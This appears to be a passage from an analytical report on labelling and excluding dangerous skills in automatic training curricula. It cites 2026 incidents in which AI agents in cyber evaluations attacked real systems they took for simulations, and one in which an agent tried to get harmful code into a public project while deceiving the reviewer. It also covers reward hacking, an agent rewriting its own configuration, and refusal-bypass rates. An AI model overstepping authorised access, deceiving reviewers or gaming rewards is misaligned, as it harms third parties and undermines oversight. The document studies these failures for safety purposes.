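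| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target system that access is not permitted | 69% | 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator that access is prohibited | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the target is real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Internal model | Fictitious company name instead of the real one | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal model | Statement in its own reasoning that the setting is real | 94.5% | 0% |

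With the stronger signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead as often as before. In the formula, $c$ rose, but $u$ did not fall because $v_{\text{real}}$ was about as high as $v_{\text{sim}}$. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by its original route, but in 22% of re-runs it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

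The result for Opus 4.7 points to a different gap, in which the model recognises that a target is real but doesn't check whether the attack is permitted. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had authorisation to access the system. A household robot could make the same mistake if it recognised that a medicine cupboard was real but didn't check whether it was allowed to open it. The recognition entry in a label should therefore cover both whether the target is real and whether the action is permitted.

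Whether the model recognised a real system also depended on what it had just been doing. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. Testing whether this model could tell real scenes from simulated ones in isolation would have greatly overestimated how well it would recognise the setting in the middle of a task.

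Instructions similarly became less effective as the task went on. When reminded which systems it could touch, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A single sentence about permission at the start of a long task may therefore give little protection by the end.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI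 found no evidence of resulting harm.

In this exercise, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do. The public versions run with such filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The deception resembled a bluff in a negotiation exercise, but the person being deceived had not agreed to take part. AISI remains unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

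All of these incidents happened during evaluations, after the models had learned the relevant skills. They show that a model with access to real targets can use a skill against them during an exercise, and that it may misjudge the setting or go ahead regardless. They don't show which training tasks taught the skill or how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The figure of six runs in 141,006, about 1 in 23,500, isn't the rate at which models misjudge a setting, because nobody knows how many of the runs gave the model access to a real target.

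### What simulated training may teach about simulations

Anthropic also searched its training records for the origin of the behaviour and found no single cause. The company suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. An automatic curriculum that runs entirely in simulation could produce the same bias, since that assumption would be correct in every training task.

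In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that a website or application was fake. Most of these cases came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The behaviour became rarer during training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward it.

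Generators are likely to create impossible tasks by accident, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests how to use such tasks well. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more environments that teach it to respect limits. In one type, the developers block the solution to an ordinary task for a legitimate reason and reward the model only for accepting failure. A model grader rated how biased each model's reasoning was towards continuing, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The mean was about 2.8 for the version with extra training and 4.1 for the released model. The test used only twelve scenarios, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

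The researchers also told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When they re-ran the task from the point where the model's practice target had gone offline, it always gave up within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the command didn't work. Developers can therefore give every generated task a working command to end it, and avoid penalising a model that has good reason to use it.

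### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers intended. If the success test counts plates left on the table, the household robot might hide them in a drawer. This is harmless in a virtual flat, and someone labelling skills only by their effects in the training world might dismiss it as a scoring error.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025, is a reason to take more seriously the risk that a skill harmless in simulation will be dangerous in use. Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the finding in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Language models that discovered cheats during reinforcement learning on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, including cooperating with malicious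 users and attempting to sabotage code. When the developers' prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but this led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere.

A later experiment by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. It used a simplified simulation of another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The simulation required little technical ability, so the difference reflects willingness more than skill. As with the other replicas, it is uncertain how far the result applies to real systems.

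The training-world entry in a label therefore has to include the prompt as well as the objects and the physics. Two robots could learn to hide plates in the same virtual kitchen, one with permission and one against its instructions, and the second might learn a more general habit of breaking rules. Since the generator usually writes the prompt too, developers can record and control it.

The wording of the permission probably matters. A prompt that allows cheating "because this is only a simulation" could encourage the reasoning that failed in the Mythos 5 incident. An explicit permission, such as "in this exercise the operator allows you to hide the plates", ties the behaviour to permission, which the learner can look for later. The experiments with Opus 4.7 are consistent with this, because statements about permission changed its behaviour while evidence that the situation was real did not.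 But none of these studies compared the two wordings in training.

A learner may also respond to the scoring more than to the setting. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in deployment. Such a robot could leave the toaster alone when it detected a scorer and use it when it detected none. Developers should therefore also run some tests without visible signs of scoring.

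### The open-ended reality gap

Much of the evidence on recognition comes from language models, which already act on real computers. For robots, a more basic uncertainty is whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to the real world at all. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this the **open-ended reality gap**. They expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from unexpected failures when agents move from simulation to the real world. Practical systems have to make this move because running the search in the real world costs too much.

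Directly measuring the gap between simulated and real performance takes a lot of work, even for one robot. Researchers need the robot, a simulation of it, a physical copy of the simulated environment and a way to compare performance in both. An open-ended system adds to the work because it may involve many interacting agents or keep generating new environments. To test POET's evolving obstacle courses this way, someone would have to build each new course by hand.

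Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose using two independent simulators. The agent trains in the less accurate one, and the more accurate one stands in for reality. For POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants of the training simulation, or rebuild the obstacle courses in a more realistic physics engine. This would be much faster than working with physical robots, but they accept that it would not fully represent a real transfer. They report no experiment using this method.

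Ecoffet and colleagues mainly worry that good behaviour will break down in the real world. A safety label also has to cover dangerous skills that continue to work there. Both problems can occur together. Suppose the household robot learned in simulation to open child locks and to stop whenever the resident raised a hand. If the real resident gestures differently, the robot may still open the locks but no longer stop. Developers should therefore test dangerous skills and safe habits separately in the second simulator.

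They should also vary the second simulator, for example by changing the friction and latch stiffness, and look at the worst result. If the robot never opens the lock in 18 of 20 versions and always opens it in the other two, its average success rate is only 10%, but the lock offers no protection in a home with a latch like those two. Even if the robot fails in all 20 versions, a real latch could be looser than any of the simulated ones.

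The proposed stand-in for reality is itself a simulation, so it tests whether a skill transfers much better than it tests whether the learner can tell real settings from simulated ones. Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the setting as fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. A learner might behave well in reality despite behaving badly in such a test, or pass the test and still mistake a real setting for a simulated one.

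### Whether labels by setting can exclude anything

A sceptic could reply that every skill is dangerous in some settings and harmless in others. Folding napkins is dangerous next to a lit candle, and breaking into a mock server is harmless. Developers could therefore approve any skill by judging it in a harmless setting, but would have to reject every skill if they considered all possible settings. Either way, the label "unsafe" would not help them decide which skills to allow.

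This objection is easier to assess with the rule written out. Let $\mathcal D$ be the list of settings that count and $\ell$ the highest acceptable probability of harm. The developers reject a skill $s$ if

$$h(s,D) > \ell \quad\text{for at least one } D \in \mathcal D,$$

with $u$ set to 1, so that the rule covers capability. If $\mathcal D$ contains only a sealed simulator, the rule rejects nothing, and if it contains every conceivable home, it rejects everything. The sceptic is therefore right that the choice of settings determines the result. But this only makes the rule empty if developers can change the list after seeing which skills it would reject. They can prevent this by fixing the list before training starts and having someone other than the curriculum's designers approve it.

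Developers should label a skill for its intended deployment and for settings that are one plausible mistake or change away. The cyber evaluations at Anthropic were supposed to run without internet access, so a label for that setting alone would have classed the skill as harmless. The setting to add there is the same machine with an open connection. For the household robot, the added settings could include a visiting child, a new appliance or a failed door sensor. This produces perhaps a dozen settings, far fewer than covering every conceivable home would require.

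A dangerous result also doesn't have to mean excluding the skill. An evaluation of hacking ability has to allow hacking, so it makes sense to close the internet connection and check that it is closed. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. In the toaster example, the same reasoning supports using the controlled plug, which lets the robot keep a skill that may be useful elsewhere.

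The objection is harder to answer for general-purpose language models. Their developers can't list all the settings where people will use them, and deceiving somebody requires only text. For a skill like deception, $a$ and $t$ may be high in almost every setting, so a label by setting will differ little from a general one. Labels by setting are more informative for skills that depend on particular objects or permissions, such as a toaster or a company's passwords, but they need updating when those objects or permissions change. For example, if a robot arm learned to force open jammed crates in a warehouse without children or medicines, its label would no longer apply once the manufacturer sold the same arm for use in homes.

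## Dual-use skills and the cost of leaving them out

Some skills are valuable and dangerous in the same setting, so labeling the setting isn't enough to decide whether to teach them. A household robot that can open a locked door without a key could reach a resident who has collapsed in the bathroom, but it could also let a burglar into the flat. Leaving out a **dual-use** skill like this removes the benefit along with the danger, and may also unintentionally weaken other skills.

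### Four options

A developer can exclude a dual-use skill, teach part of it, teach all of it with limits on its use, or teach all of it and restrict who has access.

| Option | Locked doors, for the household robot | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | The curriculum contains no tasks about locks | Other tasks teach the skill anyway |
| Teach in part | The robot practises on bathroom doors with an emergency release, but not on front doors | What it learns carries over to front doors |
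| Limit use | The robot learns to open any lock, but does so only after a fall alarm and with a relative's consent | Someone fakes the alarm or gets round the check |
| Restrict access | Only ambulance services receive robots with the trained policy | Someone copies the policy or misuses one of these robots |

Excluding a skill or teaching only part of it changes what the robot learns, so a thief who copies its policy gets less. Limits on use or access leave the whole skill in the policy, so safety depends on those limits continuing to hold.

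The safeguards on the language model Claude Fable 5 show how a developer can limit use. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside the model, which sort requests about computer security into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, offer attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), are everyday work for security professionals but could do great harm. Anthropic expects to block these until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
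- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, should go through.

The prohibited class includes some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as getting past antivirus software. Anthropic also weighs how much attackers and defenders each gain from a skill, so having a good use isn't enough to make it acceptable.

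The boundaries can also change over time. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix a flaw once many models can find it. A definition that uses this test needs a date and regular updates, because a skill's classification can change even when the model does not.

### Comparing learners with and without the tasks

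To measure the cost of exclusion, developers can train two groups of learners that differ only in whether they practise the flagged tasks. Both groups start from the same policy and train for the same number of steps, with neutral tasks replacing the flagged ones in the second group. Every learner then takes the same tests of the excluded skill, of related skills and of unrelated ones. For each set of tests $g$, the cost is

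$$C_g=\bar S_g^{\text{with}}-\bar S_g^{\text{without}},$$

where $\bar S_g$ is a group's average success rate. The results for the household robot might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Tests | With lock tasks | Without lock tasks | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded skill: opening unfamiliar locked doors | 82% | 14% | 68 |
| Related skills: freeing stuck drawers, fitting battery covers | 76% | 61% | 15 |
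| Unrelated skills: folding laundry, watering plants | 80% | 79% | 1 |

The first row shows whether the exclusion worked. If the second group had scored 75% on locked doors, other tasks would have been teaching the skill, and the developers would be giving up useful practice for almost no gain in safety. The second row shows the side effects. The difference in the third row is probably due to chance, because with five learners in each group and a standard deviation of 4 points between learners, any difference below about 6 points is compatible with no effect.

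With an automatic curriculum, developers can run this comparison in two ways. They can replay a recorded sequence of tasks and swap out the flagged ones, which isolates the effect of those tasks. Or they can let the generator run freely under the exclusion rule, which will also change the tasks it generates afterwards. Free runs need more repetitions because their task sequences will diverge even without the rule. But they show what the rule would do in practice, which developers need to know before adopting it.

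Developers should also measure how much extra training the second group needs to reach 82% on locked doors. If it needs very little, developers can easily restore the skill later, but so can anyone who steals the policy.

### When a removed task was a stepping stone

Excluding a task can also weaken skills that seem unrelated to it. In *POET*, Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) describe a simulated two-legged walker that learned to cross flat ground without standing up fully. The POET algorithm, which evolves obstacle courses and agents together, copied this walker into a new course with stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright policy back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. A walker trained for a long time on flat ground without transfers reached only 309.

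Suppose a developer had banned jumping because a robot that jumps can clear a stair gate. The ban would have removed the stumps from training, and the walker might have stayed at 309 on flat ground, a loss of 11%, even though walking on flat ground doesn't require jumping. This is only one example, and the comparison was with a run that blocked every transfer, not one that removed a single task.

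Wang and colleagues also tested whether a simple curriculum could replace POET's indirect routes. They picked difficult courses that POET had created and solved, then tried to train new walkers for them from scratch, starting on flat ground and moving a small step towards the target course whenever the walker did well enough. They made five attempts at each target, and none came close. If developers remove a stepping stone, they may not be able to make up for it by raising the difficulty gradually. The researchers did not delete individual courses from POET to see whether it would find another route, so the experiment doesn't show how often a single deletion blocks later learning.

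To see how such losses could add up, suppose the household robot's archive contains 100 learned tasks, and the developers flag five because those tasks could help the robot get past a lock.

| Flagged task | Other tasks that become unreachable if only this one is removed |
|---|---|
| Slide a thin card behind a latch | 4, including freeing paper stuck in a printer |
| Feel when a pin inside a lock moves | 3, including pressing a battery in until it clicks |
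| Turn a worn key without snapping it | 3, including winding an old clock |
| Take off a door handle | 0 |
| Lift a window catch from outside | 0 |

Removing each of the five tasks separately and adding up the losses gives a total of ten other tasks, but removing all five together makes twelve unreachable. The robot can learn the two additional tasks, such as fitting a new hinge, after practising on either the door handle or the window catch, so it loses them only when both are removed.

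Let $T$ be the full set of tasks, $X$ the removed ones and $R(A)$ the tasks the learner can reach when the tasks in $A$ are available. If every task in $T$ was reachable before, the indirect loss is

$$L(X)=|R(T)|-|R(T\setminus X)|-|X|.$$

Here that is $100-83-5=12$. The developers removed 5% of the curriculum and lost 17% of it.

In practice, nobody would know these numbers in advance. An archive records only the route the learner took, and there may be others. A generator that can't use the card and the latch might teach the printer task another way, in which case twelve is too high a count of the lost tasks. Twelve could also be too low, because the full curriculum might have gone on to build new tasks from those twelve. If the exclusion rule was in place from the start, the archive would contain only the 83 tasks and no sign that any were missing.

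Developers can sometimes keep the useful part of a stepping stone. The robot could practise sliding a card between the pages of a book, which involves much the same movement without a lock. Developers could train a third group of matched learners on this version, then check whether they can learn the printer task and whether they still do badly on locked doors.

### Evidence from filtered biology texts

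In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the matched-learner test for knowledge. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text without documents on biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the filtered models repeated a little text to replace what was removed.

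The filter first checked each document for a list of key terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, passed without further checks. The strict version removed the rest, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the documents with two or more terms in the final phase and let almost half of them through. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

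The tests covered all three kinds of ability:

- For the excluded knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.
- For related knowledge, they used high-school and college biology questions.
- For unrelated knowledge, they used questions on 53 other subjects, along with tests of reading and common sense.

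The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each WMDP-Bio answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects on general abilities as minor and found no apparent net loss outside biology.

They also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A test for an excluded robot skill needs a similar check. If a badly modelled lock opens whenever the robot shakes the door, the robot can pass the test without having the skill.

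The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the excluded subjects, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. The training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing would be cheap for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

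The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This result is especially relevant to curricula because their learners keep training. If skills behave similarly, a skill that developers suppressed after training could come back during unrelated practice, while an excluded skill would appear only if a later task taught it.

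### Why skills may behave differently from knowledge

Filtering removes knowledge from the model but doesn't stop the model from using knowledge that someone supplies. In tests, the filtered models did well when the question included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. An agent with web access might therefore make up for an excluded fact by looking it up. A robot can't get a physical skill from a web page as easily, so excluding one may be more durable in this respect.

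Skills are probably harder to exclude in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these, unlike propensities such as using toxic language, are precise and come from a small subset of documents. In other studies, models trained on text without toxic or harmful material were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. A robot can also learn to open locks by practising on stiff drawers and stuck windows, so there may be no small set of tasks to remove.

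The experiment also can't show the stepping-stone losses that can occur in a curriculum, where removing a task changes which tasks come later. The documents already existed, so removing one could not change which others were written. O'Brien and colleagues also used an existing benchmark as their target, so they did not have to define the boundary themselves. Their models were small and had no training in following instructions, and the tests measured what the models knew rather than what they could do.

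In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information and added the results to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models' ignorance more robust. This often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions. An incomplete version of a task might likewise teach more than its designers intended, so they should test its effect on the excluded skill.

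### Comparisons in reinforcement learning

Some experiments have varied the tasks used in reinforcement learning. For example, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares single and mixed edits. Nobody had flagged those tasks as dangerous, so the experiment compares useful kinds of practice and does not test the effect of excluding tasks for safety.

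Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that added flawed tasks rather than removing them. The company trained a model on 80 real environments in which a model had cheated during training or could have done so. In simulated tests, the model misbehaved more severely after this training than before it.

The experiment suggests that excluding or repairing such environments has a large benefit, but it doesn't properly test whether the model would lose useful skills, because it compares the model with an earlier version that had less training overall. A better comparison would be a model trained for equally long on 80 repaired environments. It should also test ordinary coding and tool use, to show whether the flawed environments had taught anything useful.

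Anthropic taught a version of Mythos 5 to respect limits by adding training environments. This suggests that developers can sometimes improve a propensity by adding tasks, without removing those that teach a capability.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after the 2026 cyber incidents. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment, and modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments remained paused until they could be reviewed manually, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

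The main text of the announcement does not define "higher-risk", but the conditions for restarting give some idea of where the line was. They concern whether reviewers have checked an environment and whether the company can catch a model that tries to get out. An environment that teaches a model to write exploits could meet both, so the pause seems to have dealt mainly with harm during training. It doesn't provide a rule for deciding which skills a model should have.

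In an earlier freeze, in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated those only after repairs. When an environment's scoring or setup is at fault, repairing it keeps useful practice that would be lost by excluding it. Repair still depends on good review, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

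Developers can also remove a habit after a model has learned it. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating in Claude Mythos Preview, went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments. It lost three days of training, including anything useful the model had learned in that time. With an automatic curriculum, developers would also have to roll back the curriculum's archive.

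### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept a dangerous skill in GPT-6 Astra and restricted who could use it. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

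OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to open its advanced cyber functions only to selected users, first a small group of testers and then defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. For other users, it limited use by training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding classifiers and setting a stricter boundary for accounts it considered higher-risk. In tests with prompts designed to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

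Such limits can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expected its safeguards to sometimes slow, pause or stop it, even when it doesn't appear directly related to security. A fair comparison would weigh these losses against those from leaving the skill out of training. The matched-learner test could include a third group with the full skill and active safeguards. That group might do worse on unrelated tasks than a group that never learned the skill.

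Teaching a dangerous skill also slows training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, delayed certain larger runs for longer, and was still holding back some smaller ones on 1 September. In a separate account of its security changes, OpenAI says it requires its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra or cyber models, and that many workloads remain paused until they meet this standard.

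Leaving cybersecurity out of training might have been difficult in any case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had advanced significantly in both coding and cybersecurity. Finding a security flaw requires understanding what a program does, so training in either skill probably improves the other. Only a matched comparison could show how much coding ability a model would lose if its training excluded cybersecurity.

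### The case for exclusion

An attacker can't get a model to use a skill it doesn't have. Astra's refusals failed for 8.5% of the test requests. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get past the refusals 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and account checks. But all of these safeguards have to keep working for as long as the model is in use.

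Exclusion is most attractive when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that contain everything it has learned. Anyone can then change the model and run it without filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues mainly had this situation in mind, and they recommend filtering as one of several layers of protection.

Restricting access also does little to reduce harm that a model causes on its own. OpenAI plans for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and notes that a model can take such actions during internal development too. The cyber incidents in 2026 happened while approved testers were using the models, so choosing customers carefully would not have prevented them. Models without the skill could have done much less damage.

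### The case for teaching defenders

Defenders often need the same skills as attackers. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. A model without those skills would have left both flaws for someone else to find.

Leaving out a skill also has less effect if other developers teach it. In a plan for defensive cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay limited to a few leading American laboratories for long. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, a developer that leaves out a skill might keep it from the public for less than a year. Defenders without access to the skill would then face attackers who have it.

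OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because, according to Fortune (2026), it sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A delay could also be very valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws, though they may need a capable model to find those flaws.

The benefit to defenders may justify teaching only part of a skill. Anthropic agrees with the common view among security experts that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly. Yet it blocks Fable 5 from automatically generating exploits, because these help attackers more directly. Similarly, the household robot could learn to recognise a weak lock and tell the resident, without learning to open it.

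A developer can also exclude a skill for most users and still provide it to trusted ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use knowledge out of its model and give approved users a separate database of the removed material. This works for facts because the filtered models could use passages supplied to them. For the locked-door skill, the manufacturer would probably need to train a separate policy and install it only on the ambulance service's robots.

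The disagreement between the two sides can be written as a comparison. Let $H$ be the expected harm from the skill without restrictions, $q$ the share of that harm that restricted access prevents, and $d$ the share of the remaining harm that would happen anyway because other systems have the skill. Let $B$ be the value that restricted access keeps and exclusion loses, including any stepping-stone losses. Exclusion is better when

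$$(1-q)(1-d)H>B.$$

With $H=100$, $q=0.9$ and $d=0.5$, the left side is 5, so if $B$ is 8, restricting access is better than excluding the skill. The left side rises to 10, and exclusion becomes better, if the restrictions prevent only 80% of the harm, or if they still prevent 90% but no other system has the skill.

Developers can estimate part of $B$ with matched learners and part of $q$ by hiring people to attack the safeguards. They have less control over $d$, which can rise as soon as a competitor releases a new model. A developer that excludes a skill because no other system has it should therefore decide in advance when to reconsider, and store the removed tasks securely in case it later needs to teach the skill.

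## Why generated tasks drift outside a fixed hazard list

Developers can decide whether to exclude or restrict a dangerous skill only if somebody has recognised the danger. A hazard list covers only the dangers people have thought of so far. Because an automatic curriculum keeps inventing tasks, it may eventually propose an **out-of-taxonomy task**, which is any task, dangerous or not, that fits no category on the list. Suppose the household robot's list covers burns, cuts, falls, medicines, locks and private data. Learning to imitate the resident's voice on the telephone fits none of these categories, but a fraudster could use that skill to impersonate the resident.

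Researchers have a formal argument about why such surprises keep coming, but it proves less than it first seems to.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

The argument starts from a definition of open-endedness by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which could be research papers, game strategies or training tasks. An observer studies the first $t$ artifacts and builds a model to predict later ones. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly that model predicts artifact $T$. The system is **novel** to the observer if

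$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, then for every later artifact there is an even later one that is harder to predict. The system is **learnable** if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that studying more of the history always improves the prediction. An open-ended system meets both conditions. A developer who read the robot's first 100 tasks and then stopped would keep meeting tasks that were harder to anticipate. A colleague who read on to task 500 would predict task 501 better.

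Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television to show why both conditions are needed. A screen of random noise stops being novel once the observer learns how the noise is distributed. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the screen stays surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

The definition also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new. Whether a curriculum goes beyond a hazard list therefore depends partly on who wrote the list, since an electrician and a nurse would overlook different hazards.

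### Approvals that stop applying

Sheth and colleagues, in the version of their position paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, add harm to this framework. Let $h(X)$ be the harm from an artifact and $M_t$ the observer's model at time $t$. The estimated risk of a future artifact is

$$R_t(X_T)=\mathbb{E}[h(X_T)\mid M_t],$$

and an artifact is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is at most $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if

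$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(X_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(X_{t^*})>\epsilon .$$

Suppose the risk limit is 0.01. Task 120, making tea, has an estimated risk of 0.002, and task 900, refilling a paraffin heater, has an estimated risk of 0.05. A reviewer who approved the whole curriculum based on the tea task would not have checked the heater task, which exceeds the limit.

In this formula, the same model estimates both risks, so the observer at time $t$ could already tell that the heater task would be too dangerous. An unlisted hazard is worse, because the estimate stays low while the true expected harm is high:

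$$R_t(X_{t^*})\le\epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[h(X_{t^*})]>\epsilon .$$

Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on a user's behalf, as an early sign of approvals becoming outdated. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. This supports checking a system repeatedly, but it is weaker evidence about hazard lists because the agent changed its own instructions rather than receiving new tasks from a generator.

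### What novelty does and doesn't imply

Novelty implies that a fixed observer will keep meeting artifacts that are harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss means the observer gave the artifact a higher probability. If so, there will always be later artifacts that the observer considered less likely.

Tasks can keep getting more novel without getting more dangerous, because harm isn't part of the definition of novelty. A generator could invent new ways to fold napkins for years, and its tasks could stay novel and learnable without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues make a similar point about a parallel formula for alignment with human values, which they say can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

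A broad hazard category can still apply even if every new task surprises the developer. For example, "contact that heats a person's skin above 45 °C" covers stoves, hair straighteners and appliances that nobody has invented yet. A narrow category such as "hot pans" would fail to cover new tasks much sooner.

The increase in surprise can also be tiny. If the developer's loss on successive tasks were 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, it would rise forever without reaching 1. The definition allows a generator to repeat itself almost all the time, as long as a harder task eventually appears.

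Finally, Hughes and colleagues note that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". Researchers found that simple strategies even amateurs could learn beat reimplementations of the Go program AlphaZero, so a long search had missed something basic. Similarly, a curriculum could run for months without proposing the voice task, and this would be no evidence that the generator will never propose it.

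To show that generated tasks will drift outside a particular hazard list, developers therefore need to identify what would cause the drift. Three mechanisms could do so.

### Novelty rewards push away from the archive

Many generators lose reward for proposing tasks that resemble earlier ones. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, give a precise version for a language model that writes mathematics questions. The system stores earlier questions in a memory and penalises a new question $q$ by

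$$P(q)=0.5\,\big[P_{\max}(q)-0.5\big]_+ + 0.5\,\big[P_{\text{mean}}(q)-0.25\big]_+ .$$

$P_{\max}$ is the similarity to the closest stored question, $P_{\text{mean}}$ is the average similarity to all stored questions, and a bracketed term counts as zero if it is negative. A question with a maximum of 0.9 and an average of 0.45 has a penalty of 0.3, while one with a maximum of 0.4 and an average of 0.2 has no penalty. The first term discourages copies, and the second pushes the generator away from the centre of its earlier questions.

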